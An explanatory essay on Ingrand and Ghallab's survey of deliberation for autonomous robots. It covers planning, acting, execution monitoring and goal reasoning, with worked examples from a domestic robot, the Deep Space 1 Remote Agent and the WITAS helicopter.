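# Ingrand and Ghallab's survey of deliberation for autonomous robots

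## What do the two papers say, and when does a robot need to deliberate?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering it. Much of its activity requires no real decision. For example, a motor controller holds a wheel at the right speed, and a bumper switch cuts the power when the robot hits a wall. Other activity requires the robot to work out what to do next, such as which room to clean first, or whether to wait for a lift or take the ramp. Roboticists call this deliberation. Its most studied part is planning, in which a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal.

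Félix Ingrand and Malik Ghallab have argued that a robot needs more than a planner to deliberate. Both spent much of their careers at LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory of CNRS, the French national research centre. Ingrand is a CNRS researcher there and, according to his personal page, *François Félix Ingrand*, co-heads one of its robotics groups. Ghallab formerly directed the laboratory and also held a senior post at INRIA, the French computer science institute, according to the biography in Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's tutorial *Deliberation in Planning and Acting* (2017).

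Ingrand and Ghallab set out their argument in two papers, both with Ingrand as first author. The shorter, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is a perspective paper in the journal *AI Communications* that gives an overview of "autonomous deliberate action in robotics". According to its abstract, robotics and artificial intelligence began in close partnership and then drifted apart for decades. Ingrand and Ghallab saw the partnership reviving, and credited this to more mature techniques in both fields, robots that were easier to obtain and had better sensors and motors, and a clearer understanding of the scientific problems where the two fields meet. They wanted the paper to help that revival, and they called for a broad understanding of what deliberation includes.

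The longer paper, *Deliberation for autonomous robots*, is a survey of the research. It was published in volume 247 of *Artificial Intelligence* in June 2017, but Ingrand's publication list gives 2014 as the year of acceptance. Work on it was under way by 2013, when Ghallab said in *Acting is the Purpose of Planning*, a keynote talk at a planning and robotics workshop in Rome, that some of the talk's ideas came from collaborating with Ingrand on the survey. The survey is therefore about three years older than its printed date suggests. The literature it covers stops in 2014, before most of the work in which large neural networks learned to control robots directly from camera images.

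### What counts as deliberating

Ingrand and Ghallab say that a robot acts deliberately when it acts to achieve an objective and sound reasoning about that objective can justify its actions. They define deliberation as any computation the robot needs to act this way.

An action must meet both halves of the definition to count as deliberate. A robot that wanders at random and happens to roll onto its charger has done something useful, but it fails the first half because it did not go there in order to charge. A robot with a nearly flat battery that heads for the charger through a door it has on record as locked has an objective, but it fails the second half because no sound reasoning supports the route.

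The definition specifies the purpose of the computation but not the method, which could be logical inference, a calculation with probabilities, or a search through a geometric map. This breadth lets Ingrand and Ghallab count perception and learning as deliberation, along with planning. But the definition doesn't settle whether an action "can be justified" only if the robot itself has worked out the reasons, or also if an engineer could supply them afterwards. The difference hardly matters for a planner, because people can inspect the plan and the model behind it, but it matters a good deal for a robot whose choices come from a trained network.

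Ingrand and Ghallab call the layer below deliberation the platform. It consists of the robot's devices, such as the wheel controller and the bumper switch, and the sensory-motor functions that carry out commands without deliberating. The designer partly decides where the platform ends. A team may treat "drive to this point" as a single command and leave the platform to find a clear path, or it may have the robot deliberate about the path, since a route through a crowded hallway can take longer or annoy people.

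### Autonomy and diversity together

Many useful robots do not deliberate, and Ingrand and Ghallab do not suggest that they should. In their view, a robot needs to deliberate only if it must both work without a human operator and handle a variety of environments, tasks and interactions.

A robotic lawn mower meets the first condition because nobody steers it, but it has only one task and a narrow range of places in which to do it. Its designers could anticipate nearly everything that happens on a lawn and build in the responses, so they have in effect done the deliberating in advance. This works as long as the lawn resembles the ones they had in mind. On a slope that is too steep or too wet, the mower gets stuck and its owner has to decide what to do.

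A fixed arm in a car factory also doesn't need to deliberate. Welding a car body isn't simple, but the factory has removed the variety from the job. Each body arrives at the same place in the same position, and fences keep people out. If a part arrives crooked, the line stops and a technician takes over. A surgical robot under a surgeon's direct control does face variety, because no two patients are alike, but the surgeon does the understanding and deciding, and the robot carries out the surgeon's movements.

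The Mars rover is harder to place because the rule gives an answer in degrees. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can drive a rover with a joystick, and no engineer has seen the ground it is about to cross. However, a large team on Earth studies the rover's pictures and sends it instructions, so a rover that stops whenever it is unsure can get by with very little deliberation of its own. Each stop may last until the next exchange with Earth, so the more a mission wants done between two contacts, the more the rover has to work out for itself.

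A domestic robot fully meets both conditions. Homes differ from one another and change from hour to hour, the chores are open-ended, and the residents bought the robot so they wouldn't have to supervise it. No designer can list every situation in advance. Engineers could reprogram the robot for each household, but that would be absurdly expensive. According to the survey's abstract, deliberation should lower the cost of deployment as well as make a robot more adaptable and robust.

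A self-driving car and this domestic robot face different kinds of diversity. The car meets an enormous range of roads, weather and human behaviour, and often has a fraction of a second to respond, with lives at stake. Its task hardly varies, though, because it always has to take people to an address while following written traffic laws. The domestic robot can usually pause for several seconds, and most of its mistakes cause only minor damage, such as broken crockery, but it has to combine far more kinds of tasks and handle far more kinds of objects. A car therefore needs deliberation mostly to interpret and predict what is around it, whereas a domestic robot also has to work out what its task involves.

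One weakness of the rule is that diversity has no unit and the amount designers can cover in advance is not fixed. The argument assumes that beyond some point designers can no longer foresee enough situations, so the robot must reason for itself. But training on a very large and varied set of examples can also cover situations in advance, without anyone having to foresee each one. If such training can cover enough situations, some robots that would need explicit deliberation under the rule may manage with less of it. The survey could not include evidence on this possibility that appeared after its cut-off date.

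### Six functions and one meal

Ingrand and Ghallab divide deliberation into six functions. Suppose that someone asks a domestic robot to serve dinner for two.

**Planning** combines prediction with search. The robot uses a model of what its actions require and cause to search for a combination of actions that ends with two people seated with a hot meal. It might plan to put the plates on the table first and serve the soup last, because its model predicts that soup cools.

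**Acting** turns the steps of the plan into movement. "Get the bowls from the cupboard" is one step in the plan, but the robot still has to work out which hand to use and whether the door slides or swings, and to adjust as the door moves. Ingrand and Ghallab treat this as a separate form of deliberation with its own kind of model.

**Observing** supplies the facts that the rest depends on. It covers recognising objects (this is a soup bowl), situations (that chair is taken), events and what people are doing. It also includes deciding where to look. For example, a robot that needs to know how many bowls are in a closed cupboard must go and open the door.

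**Monitoring** compares what the robot predicted with what it observes. If the robot planned on two clean bowls but finds only one in the cupboard, monitoring should detect the mismatch, find the likely cause (the other bowl is in the dishwasher) and start a repair.

**Goal reasoning** is how the robot reconsiders its objectives. If a diner calls to cancel, or a pan on the stove begins to smoke, the robot may still be able to carry out its plan, but it has to decide whether it should. It might drop a goal, postpone it, or take on a new one.

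**Learning** improves the models that the other functions use. After a week in the house, the robot might estimate better how hard to pull the drawer that sticks, or how long the stove takes to heat a litre of soup.

The functions do not run in the order listed. When the bowl is missing, monitoring can detect the problem only by comparing a prediction from planning with a fact from observing. Acting may be able to fix the problem by taking a mug instead, or the robot may need a new plan. If there is nothing to serve soup in, the robot has to reconsider its goal. A robot with an excellent planner but a weak version of any other function would still fail to serve dinner, and this is the core of Ingrand and Ghallab's case against treating deliberation as planning alone.

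All of this takes time, and a robot that computes the best order of service while the soup goes cold has reasoned badly in practice. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022), which summarises the survey, notes that Ingrand and Ghallab recognise this limit. They call for a further layer of reasoning that balances time spent deliberating against time spent acting, according to the current goals and constraints.

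The two abstracts list different functions. The survey's abstract names planning, acting, monitoring, observing and learning. It leaves out goal reasoning because the survey treats it as the top level of monitoring, where the robot checks its commitments as well as its plan. That is reasonable, since both functions begin with a mismatch between what the robot expected and what it finds. They differ in what happens to the goal, which the robot can keep when it finds only one bowl in the cupboard but not when the guest cancels. The 2014 paper's abstract includes goal reasoning, uses "perceiving" instead of "observing", and omits learning. These differences look like matters of grouping and emphasis rather than a change of view about what a robot has to do.

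### What the survey covers and leaves out

Ingrand and Ghallab favoured papers with "a clear robotics content" and an interest in integrating several deliberation functions. This choice excludes a large body of planning research that nobody had tried on a robot, but it suits their argument, which is about how the functions work together. The systems they review were built by people who already cared about integration, so they are not a fair sample of the robots of their day.

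Ingrand and Ghallab have worked on such systems themselves. Ingrand worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, on PRS, a system that selects and runs stored procedures as events occur. Ingrand later spent a year at NASA's Ames Research Center working on IDEA, a control architecture built around planning, and has also published many papers on dependable robot software, starting well before the survey. This experience gives their judgements about integration some authority. It probably also inclines them towards explicit models that an engineer can read and check, and away from the reactive tradition, in which sensor readings trigger actions more or less directly.

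The survey does not cover interaction between robots and people or interaction among several robots. The first omission matters little for a robot in a laboratory or on another planet, but it removes a good part of the problem in the dinner example. There, the robot has to understand what "dinner for two" means in this household, hand someone a hot bowl without scalding them, and behave so that the diners can guess what it will do next. Each of these would draw on all six functions, and a robot could perform well by the survey's standards and still interact badly with the diners.

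Ingrand and Ghallab use the six functions to divide up the work of deliberation and to compare systems that different groups built for different purposes. They do not offer a unifying theory. The division does not establish that there must be six functions, as the differences between the abstracts suggest, and an engineer cannot learn from it how to make the models behind one function agree with those behind another.

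## How does a robot get from a plan to movement?

A robot must turn a plan step such as "open the door" into commands its motors can carry out. The work this takes depends on how much the planner got right in advance.

### Prediction and search

A planner uses a descriptive model to predict the state *s′* that results from taking an action *a* in a state *s*, which describes the robot and its surroundings. It repeats this for other actions from *s* and further actions from *s′* until a chain of predictions ends in a state that satisfies the goal. In the classical form of this model, each action has preconditions and effects. For example, "open the door" might require that the robot is beside the door with a free hand, and its effect is that the door is open.

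Planners have become very good at searching through such models. Ingrand and Ghallab claim that weak prediction now holds robots back more than slow search does. If the model of "open the door" leaves out locks, a faster planner will still plan routes through locked doors.

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) make a related argument to planning researchers in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*. They complain that the field has produced many planners but very few "actors", systems that also work out how to perform what they have chosen to do, and they think this is a main reason why automated planning has found so few practical uses. Much of the field, they say, assumed that robot manufacturers would package low-level commands into actions such as "goto" and "take". The manufacturers avoided the problem by building automated warehouses, where the surroundings are simple enough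 not to need such actions.

Ingrand and Ghallab's best example is a system for managing the car terminal at the port of Bremen, which has over 120,000 storage places. The top-level plan for a car never changes and is easy to write by hand: unload it, unpack it, store it, wait for an order, treat it, deliver it. Carrying out a step like "store" is harder, because a car may arrive damaged, the chosen area may be unavailable, and different areas have different parking procedures. The example is good evidence that a trivial plan can be hard to carry out, but weaker evidence that search no longer matters, since allocating thousands of cars to spaces is itself a sizeable search problem.

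### Where to put the effort

Ingrand and Ghallab say a robot can be designed to rely mainly on planning, to rely mainly on acting, or to split the work between them. They consider the first two designs inadequate.

A designer who relies on planning wants a plan detailed enough to carry out almost mechanically, but much of that detail isn't available in advance. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) use the example of taking a book from a shelf. Beforehand, it is enough to know where the book is, whether it is within reach and whether a hand is free. People don't work out in advance how much room their fingers will have. A planner that included this detail would need a far more elaborate model and a longer search, and its plan would fail if someone had moved the next book along.

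A designer who relies on acting gives the robot good skills and little or no lookahead. This can be enough for many tasks. The same textbook describes a hotel guest who sets off for his room after breakfast, takes the stairs because the lift is on another floor, and turns back when he realises his key is still on the table. He deliberates throughout without needing a plan. But a robot that doesn't predict the results of its actions discovers that it has done them in the wrong order only after doing them. If it picks up a heavy pot with both hands and carries it to a closed door, it has performed each skill correctly but has no free hand to open the door. Programmers can write a special procedure for pots and doors, but they have to write another for every new combination of tasks.

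In the balanced design, the planner chooses abstract actions and the acting function refines each one based on what the robot finds when it gets there. The right balance varies with the task. Ghallab and colleagues suggest leaving a plan incomplete as long as the possible mistakes are too minor to justify the modelling, information gathering and planning needed to avoid them. Someone travelling from Trento to Canberra books the long flight early but doesn't plan lunch at Milan airport. By the same reasoning, a robot should look further ahead when carrying boiling soup than when carrying napkins.

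In one common approach, called receding horizon planning, the robot plans part of the way to the goal, carries out one or a few actions, and plans again from wherever it has ended up. The robot relies on monitoring to decide when the old plan will no longer work.

### Opening a door, twice

Suppose that a robot has to bring an object from another room, and one step of its plan is "open the door". The descriptive model is enough to place that step in the plan, but it doesn't specify how to open the door. In a workshop talk, Nau (2019) listed some of the possibilities: the door may slide or swing, have its hinges on the left or right, open towards the robot or away from it, and have a knob, a lever, a push bar, a thumb latch or something else. The robot's operational model of opening doors therefore needs several skills, each with a test of when it applies.

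Nau (2016), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, writes one such skill as a short program for opening a door that is hinged on the left and opens towards the robot. The robot moves closer until it can reach the handle, and starts to monitor the door. If the door is closed, the robot unlatches it and then pulls it wide open. The unlatching step breaks down into commands to grasp the handle, turn it through a set angle and pull it a set distance. If the door has then opened a crack, the robot lets go of the handle; otherwise, the attempt has failed.

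Ghallab and colleagues point out that the attempt may have failed because the door is locked or, if the door began to turn and then stopped, because something is in the way. Suppose instead that the robot has misjudged which way the door opens. It corrects its record of the door, selects the skill for doors that open away from it, turns the handle again and pushes. The door opens, and the plan is unchanged. If the door had been locked, no skill in the library would have worked, and the robot would have needed a new plan, such as fetching a key or going through the kitchen.

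When a robot tries a second skill after the first fails, it has to start from whatever state the first attempt left. The robot may have shifted its base or knocked over an umbrella stand. A planner at a dead end can return to an earlier state because it has only predicted the actions since then.

Two models of the same action may also be inconsistent. If the descriptive model requires a free hand for every door, the planner will have the robot put down its tray in front of a door that it could have pushed open with its base. Ghallab and colleagues listed deriving one kind of model from the other as an open problem. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning Using Hierarchical Operational Models*, Patra (2020) tried to remove the duplication by having the planner use the acting system's operational models. Patra's real-world prototype defended computer networks against attacks, so we can't infer from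 it how well this would work with real doors.

### What uncertainty costs

The door example assumed that the state of the world was known and that each action had one outcome. Both assumptions are often false, but planning without them takes much more computation. A model with *n* variables that can each take *k* values has *k*ⁿ possible states. Twenty yes-or-no variables (such as whether the door is open or the bowl is clean) give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 states, and each additional one doubles the number.

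A planner that starts from one known state, with predictable actions, can ignore most possible states because it only examines the ones its search reaches. If actions can have several outcomes, a single sequence of actions is not enough, and the planner needs a policy, which gives an action for every state the robot might reach. When the outcomes have probabilities, the problem is a Markov decision process.

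Planning is harder when the robot can't observe everything. The robot then doesn't know which state it is in, and can at best keep a probability for each one. With the twenty variables above, that is a list of more than a million numbers, and the planner has to choose actions for possible lists instead of possible states. The model for Pearl, a mobile robot built to help elderly people, had only 516 states, about as many as nine yes-or-no variables produce. That was already too many for the planner to handle as a single problem, so the developers had to break it into a hierarchy of smaller ones.

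Approximate methods have since raised the limit. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) reviews a system called AOS, which represents the robot's uncertainty by a sample of possible states and can handle tens of thousands of them. It usually plans only the next action instead of computing a complete policy.

An alternative that takes less computation is to plan as if the world were predictable and replan when something unexpected happens. This works surprisingly often, since the skills handle many of the smaller deviations. Its weakness, as Wertheim and Brafman note, is that the plans never include actions just to gather information. For example, the planner will never send the robot to check whether a door is locked before having it carry a heavy tray there.

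### Six families of acting systems

Ingrand and Ghallab group acting systems by how they represent the know-how for carrying out an action.

The simplest method is a **direct mapping**, in which each planned action corresponds to a fixed command or routine. This is adequate for the factory welding arm, but if the routine fails, the robot has no alternative.

In PRS, which Ingrand worked on at SRI, programmers write alternative procedures and attach to each one the goal or event it is for and the conditions in which it applies. PRS compares these with a database of current facts and can switch procedures when the facts change. Nau's door-opening skill takes this approach and runs on an engine based on OpenPRS, a version of PRS. PRS reacts well, but its procedures include no predictions of their results. It therefore can't compare what two procedures would achieve, and it has nothing to run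 if nobody has written a suitable one.

**Automata and Petri nets** make the flow of control explicit, which helps with verification. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A Petri net uses tokens that move through a network, which makes it convenient for activities that run at the same time. For example, it can require that the gripper has closed and the base has stopped before the arm lifts. But the designer has to put every response into the diagram, and diagrams grow quickly when a robot has many tasks.

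The robot can use **logic** to deduce what must be true after a series of actions, then use the result to fill gaps in a partly specified program. This links planning and acting closely, since both can use the same formulas. But the deductions can take too long for a moving robot, and noisy sensor readings are hard to translate into statements that are true or false.

**Constraint-based** systems handle time best. Many of them represent a plan as a set of timelines, such as one for the arm and one for the battery, with constraints between them. IxTeT, from LAAS, can adjust such a plan while the robot carries it out. T-REX, which has controlled autonomous underwater vehicles, divides the work among components that plan over different lengths of time and have different deadlines for responding. In RMPL, an engineer specifies the states a device should pass through, and the software uses a model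 of the device to find the commands that produce them.

IDEA, the architecture Ingrand worked on at NASA, goes furthest in merging the two functions, because it uses a planner even for short-term reactions. Planning and acting share one model, which removes the risk of inconsistency in the door example. But planning each reaction takes time. IDEA's shortest cycle was about one second, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels a metre. That may be fast enough for choosing a rover's next activity, but a faster system has to stop the robot when a child runs in front of it.

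**Probabilistic** systems choose actions according to how likely they are to succeed. They suit tasks where the same grasp works on some attempts and fails on others. However, they need reasonable estimates of those probabilities, and they are the most limited by growth in the number of states.

### When the robot does not control the clock

Constraint-based systems have to allow for durations the robot cannot control. For example, a robot can decide when to start the stove but not how long a guest will take to arrive. A plan is *dynamically controllable* if the robot has a strategy for timing its own actions, based only on what has already happened, that satisfies every time constraint however long the uncontrolled activities take.

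As an illustration, suppose that a guest phones the domestic robot when setting off. The drive takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the robot can't influence it. Heating the meal takes exactly 3 minutes, and the meal must be ready between 0 and *w* minutes after the guest arrives. If the guest arrives at minute *A* and the heating starts at minute *H*, the constraint is

*A* ≤ *H* + 3 ≤ *A* + *w*, which is the same as *A* − 3 ≤ *H* ≤ *A* − 3 + *w*.

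With *w* = 2, the heating has to start between 3 minutes and 1 minute before the guest arrives. If the robot knew the arrival time in advance, it could start 2 minutes before, whatever that time was. But an arrival at minute 5 requires a start between minutes 2 and 4, and an arrival at minute 10 requires one between minutes 7 and 9. At minute 4, the guest is still on the road in both cases, so the robot can't tell them apart. No strategy is safe, because the meal may be ready too early if the robot has started the heating by then, and may be late if it hasn't.

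With *w* = 3, the robot can wait for the doorbell and then start heating the meal, which will be ready exactly 3 minutes after the guest arrives. The plan is dynamically controllable, but no start time fixed in advance would work, because heating would have to start between minutes 2 and 5 for the earliest arrival and between minutes 7 and 10 for the latest. A fixed start only becomes possible at *w* = 5, with heating starting at minute 7.

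A planner that checks only whether some schedule exists would therefore accept the unworkable version with *w* = 2. The version with *w* = 3 has no slack, so a robot with a one-second cycle might respond to the doorbell a second late and miss the limit. A sensible designer would allow a little more time.

### Shakey and the number of levels

The idea of placing a planner above a layer of movement routines goes back to Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI built in the late 1960s. Researchers developed STRIPS, the source of the precondition-and-effect models, for this robot. Kirsch (2019) argues in *Shakey Ever After?* that Shakey's design principles have dominated research ever since, and that their unspoken philosophical and architectural assumptions have narrowed the topics and methods that researchers consider.

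Kirsch criticises the field in general, but part of the criticism seems to apply to Ingrand and Ghallab. They reject the idea that planning is most of the problem, yet their hierarchy still runs from abstract actions at the top to movement at the bottom. However, a design can dominate because researchers never questioned it or because the alternatives did worse, and we can't tell which from its dominance alone. A robot that was organised quite differently and handled varied tasks better would be a much stronger argument against this hierarchy.

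Ingrand and Ghallab concede that the boundaries between levels blur and that three may not be the right number of levels. The door example doesn't fit the scheme neatly, since "unlatch" is a skill inside another skill. The boundaries can also move over time. According to the *Introduction*, learning can turn something a robot once had to reason about into a low-level command, much as an experienced driver stops thinking about the clutch.

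### How current systems divide the work

Wertheim and Brafman compare six systems that connect planners to robots, most of them through ROS, a widely used software framework for robotics. The systems follow the basic design that Ingrand and Ghallab recommend, in which a planner selects skills and the code for each skill moves the robot. Wertheim and Brafman use "skill" for a whole capability, such as navigation or grasping, that the planner treats as one action. They also separate the *world state*, which the planner uses, from the *execution state*, which the skills need. For example, the planner can refer to a location as "kitchen", but the navigation code needs its coordinates.

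| System | Can plan concurrent actions | Can plan for uncertain outcomes | Can plan with hidden facts and noisy sensors | Behaviour that people can define in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSPlan | Yes | With an extension | No | State machines |
| CLIPS Executive | Yes | No | No | Goal tree and skill sequences |
| PlanSys2 | Yes | No | No | Behaviour trees |
| SkiROS2 | No | No | No | Nested behaviour trees |
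| Skill-based architecture | Yes | No | No | Behaviour trees, when they replace the planner |
| AOS | No | Yes | Yes | None |

The comparison suggests that planners still face the old trade-off between handling time and handling uncertainty. Of the six systems, only AOS can plan with hidden facts and noisy sensors, but it can't plan actions that overlap in time or interrupt a skill that has started. This is a limit of these systems in 2025, and doesn't prove that nobody could combine the two.

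Several of the systems put a layer between the planner and the basic skills, often a behaviour tree. This is a branching program that repeatedly checks conditions and decides which skill to run. PlanSys2 automatically turns a plan with overlapping actions into such a tree. In SkiROS2, people can also write trees for routine jobs, and the planner can use each one as a single action. If a skill finishes without achieving its expected result, SkiROS2 retries it several times and then calls a human operator.

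Connecting planning to acting still takes a good deal of manual work. ROSPlan's users have to write the code that starts planning and sends out the resulting actions. The skill-based architecture, whose developers published a 2020 paper on describing skills with "descriptive and operational models", can automatically translate its skill descriptions into a planning problem, but it doesn't automatically carry out the resulting plan.

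In the CLIPS Executive, people write the high-level plan as a tree of goals and a planner works out how to achieve the goals at the ends of the branches, which reverses the usual order. Wertheim and Brafman propose to generalise this by letting a planner or a predefined policy be a skill that can call other planners and policies. In their example of a robot that cleans a building, one planner might choose the floor, a predefined policy the room, and another planner what to pick up, with as many levels as the job requires.

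## How does a robot notice that its plan or its goal no longer fits?

To monitor its plan, a robot has to compare predictions with observations, but the two come in different forms. A planner works with statements such as "cup-22 is on the table", while a camera produces pixels.

### Keeping track of a cup

To check the statement about cup-22, the robot has to know which patch of the image shows that cup. Roboticists call this anchoring, which means linking a symbol to the sensor data about one physical object and keeping the link correct over time. Suppose the robot puts cup-22 on the table, goes to the kitchen and returns to find two cups of the same design. Recognising both as cups doesn't tell it which one is cup-22, so it has to use their positions, or perhaps a chip in one rim. If it gets this wrong, it may refill the wrong guest's cup, and monitoring won't detect the mistake because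 the robot's record will show that cup-22 is full, as planned.

Information about an object also goes out of date. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Other Deliberation Functions*, ask how long a robot can assume that a fact still holds if no new observation contradicts it. That may be weeks for a cup on a high shelf, but less than a second for one in someone's hand. They also ask how a robot should balance observations that use a lot of resources against approximate estimates, which makes looking for things a separate planning problem.

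For example, suppose that cup-22 is missing. The robot estimates a 30% chance that it is on the dining table, which takes 5 seconds to check, and a 60% chance that it is in the dishwasher, which takes 30 seconds. If the robot starts with the table, it will search these two places for an average of 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 26 seconds, compared with 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 seconds if it starts with the dishwasher. It should therefore check the table first, even though the cup is more likely to be in the dishwasher.

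### From camera images to an overtake

Some facts are about events rather than objects, and the robot has to piece them together over time. Researchers at Linköping University worked on this with DyKnow, software that turns streams of sensor data into facts that a planner or monitor can use. They ran it on an unmanned helicopter that watched road traffic. *Bridging the sense-reasoning gap* (Heintz, Kvarnström and Doherty, 2010) describes the steps from camera images to a report of a reckless overtake.

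The system first works out where the camera is pointing, using satellite positioning, motion sensors and the angle of the camera mount. It can then convert a blob in the colour and thermal images into an object with an approximate position and speed on the ground. It doesn't yet treat the object as a car.

*From Images to Traffic Behavior*, by Heintz, Rudol and Doherty, explains the next steps of anchoring in more detail. If a tracked object stays on the road for more than 30 seconds, the system creates a "road object" and links the two. Speed and size can then suggest whether it is a car, a truck or a motorcycle. Each link is a hypothesis, and the system removes it if the object stops behaving as expected, for instance by spending too long off the road. If the tracker loses a car and later finds a vehicle, the system uses another rule to decide whether to treat it as the same car. However,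 the tracker could not yet restart automatically after losing a car.

Once the system has identified cars, it computes relations between them, such as "behind", "beside" and "close". Each change in a relation is an event, and the system looks for patterns of events called chronicles, a formalism the team took from a 1996 paper by Ghallab. A chronicle lists the events that make up an activity and the time allowed between them. In the chronicle for a left turn, the car has to enter the crossing within a second of leaving its road and leave the crossing within 10 seconds. The recogniser keeps every partial match until it is complete or one of its time limits passes.

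The chronicle for overtaking requires only that one car is behind another and later in front of it. A reckless overtake needs further conditions, such as the cars being too close while they are side by side.

The harder part was getting accurate enough positions. Heintz and colleagues simulated overtakes with different amounts of position error, running ten for each combination of error, car speed and sampling rate. The system recognised every overtake when the positions were exact. They estimated the real tracker's error at no more than 4 to 5 metres. With errors of that size, the system recognised between six and nine overtakes out of ten when it received a new position every 100 milliseconds, and between one and five when it received one every 200 milliseconds. They concluded that the faster rate should detect overtakes reliably, but that seems too strong because the system still missed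 as many as four in ten.

Traffic drones still divide the work in much the same way. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (Khanpour, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that detects, classifies and tracks vehicles, then analyses their behaviour. Better tracking would help at every later stage, since a monitor that relies on incorrect information may miss a failure or report one that hasn't happened.

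### Diagnosing a spacecraft

The program Livingstone detected faults in a spacecraft's hardware, diagnosed them and looked for ways to recover. It was part of the Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled NASA's experimental spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of a week in May 1999. The Remote Agent also had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a Mission Manager that selected goals.

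Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, built Livingstone around models of individual components. Each model lists a component's possible states, including failures, and describes how the component behaves in each one. A switch, for example, might be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Livingstone tracks the commands that the executive sends to the hardware and compares the sensor readings with the models. It doesn't need a sensor for everything. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that a combination of component states is a possible description of the spacecraft only if it is consistent with the available readings.

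Suppose the executive turns off the camera, but a sensor shows that the camera is still drawing power. The switch and the sensor can't both be working. Livingstone then searches for the most likely explanation. If a switch sticks on once in 1,000 uses and a sensor gives a false reading once in 5,000, a stuck switch is five times as likely as a faulty sensor. If the failures are independent, the chance of both at once is one in five million. Livingstone would report a stuck switch, and with these invented figures it would be wrong about one time in six.

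A further query finds the best way to recover. The executive specifies a condition, such as fuel reaching an engine, and Livingstone searches its models for a way to bring it about. If one fuel valve has stuck closed, the spacecraft might be able to restore the flow by opening an ordinary valve on a parallel line or by firing an explosive valve that works only once. The ordinary valve is the better choice because the crew on the ground may need the explosive one later. For the stuck camera switch, no command will turn the camera off, so the planner has to produce a new plan.

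NASA's test included this camera fault. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a scenario in which the switch stuck on, the plan failed, and the Remote Agent had to plan again with the camera left on. An unexpected anomaly ended the main two-day run early, with about 70% of the test objectives met, and a six-hour run later that week completed the rest. The engineers had simulated all the planned faults, although the faults looked real to the software. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Livingstone could diagnose anticipated faults on a working spacecraft with a 20 MHz main computer, but much weaker evidence about faults that nobody had thought to model.

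Ingrand and Ghallab criticize Livingstone for monitoring the spacecraft but not its interactions with the world. They find it unclear how this approach would handle a robot that fails to open a door. The robot's motors and sensors may be working while the door is locked or somebody is leaning on it. Engineers could add doors and people to the component models, but they would need to list how each can behave and estimate how likely each behavior is. That is feasible for a valve that NASA chose and tested, but much harder for an unfamiliar door.

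### Checking the plan in flight

Another approach is to work out what must stay true for the plan to succeed and check it while the robot acts. The Linköping researchers did this for their helicopter, which Ingrand and Ghallab discuss as the WITAS project. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a disaster-relief mission in which helicopters pick up boxes of supplies with an electromagnet and deliver them to injured people.

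Their planner and monitor use the same temporal logic, a formal language for stating when things must be true. For example, the condition for picking up a box is

◇[0, 5000] □[0, 1000] attached(*uav*, *box*).

The symbol ◇ means "at some time" and □ means "throughout", with times in milliseconds. So the box must become attached to the helicopter within 5 seconds and stay attached for at least another second. The extra second prevents the monitor from accepting a contact that doesn't hold.

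The monitor checks a condition by rewriting it after each sensor reading to leave only what still has to happen. With one reading per second, "attached within 5 seconds" becomes "attached within 4 seconds" if the box isn't attached yet, then "within 3 seconds", and so on. If the box becomes attached, the monitor can drop the condition. If the time runs out, the condition becomes false and the monitor reports a failure. These checks took only a fraction of the onboard processing power, and Doherty and colleagues thought obtaining the sensor data was the more likely bottleneck.

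The monitor can also derive conditions from the plan as a whole. Picking up a box makes "attached" true, and putting it down requires "attached" to be true. If no action in between changes that, the box must stay attached for the whole flight. The monitor can therefore detect a dropped box straight away, rather than on arrival, as it would if it checked each action's requirements only when the action began.

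Designers still wrote much of the monitor by hand. They specified most of the conditions and flagged which of the derived ones the system should check. They also wrote the action models from which the system derived conditions, and any emergency procedures for particular failures. Doherty and colleagues preferred having designers choose what to check over checking everything automatically, because many discrepancies don't matter. If the plan predicts an altitude of 5 metres and the reading is 4.984, there is no reason to abort the mission. Other facts may take a lot of resources to sense, or may require the helicopter to interrupt its work.

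Designers must also allow for errors in the readings. A rule that the measured speed must never exceed a limit would raise an alarm after one bad reading. A safer rule raises the alarm only if the speed stays above the limit for a set time, but the helicopter then takes longer to detect a real problem. False alarms can be worse than missing a minor failure, because a robot that keeps detecting nonexistent failures may never finish anything.

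After a failure, the helicopter cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. It may then run a recovery procedure. For example, if it failed to take off, it may lower its estimate of how many boxes it can lift. It then requests a new plan from the planner. Ingrand and Ghallab describe this as plan repair, but according to Doherty and colleagues, the first version mainly replanned and did not yet address repairing an existing plan.

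A dropped box may bounce and roll, so the robot has to observe where it ended up before it can replan. In simulated missions, the software read the position from the simulator. The team had not yet tested this part of recovery in the real world, and thought a human operator might have to help find the box.

For the robot at the door in Ingrand and Ghallab's example, a similar monitor could check that the door starts to open within a few seconds of the pull. This would detect a failure that Livingstone's models of the robot might miss, but wouldn't explain it. A designer could attach a procedure that marks the door as locked when the check fails, but the robot would then rely on the designer's guess instead of working out the cause.

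Researchers are still developing this kind of monitoring for drones. Schirmer's doctoral thesis (2026) combines behaviour trees with languages for stating conditions over time. The resulting "temporal behaviour trees" let engineers split the conditions for a complex task into modules and add monitoring to existing applications. The thesis also relates aviation safety documents to monitoring, which may help designers decide what to check.

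### When the goal is the problem

All of these recoveries keep the robot's goal, but sometimes the goal itself needs to change. In goal reasoning, the robot checks whether each goal is still feasible and relevant, and can set new ones. For example, a broken stove may make a hot dinner infeasible, while a cancelled visit makes it irrelevant.

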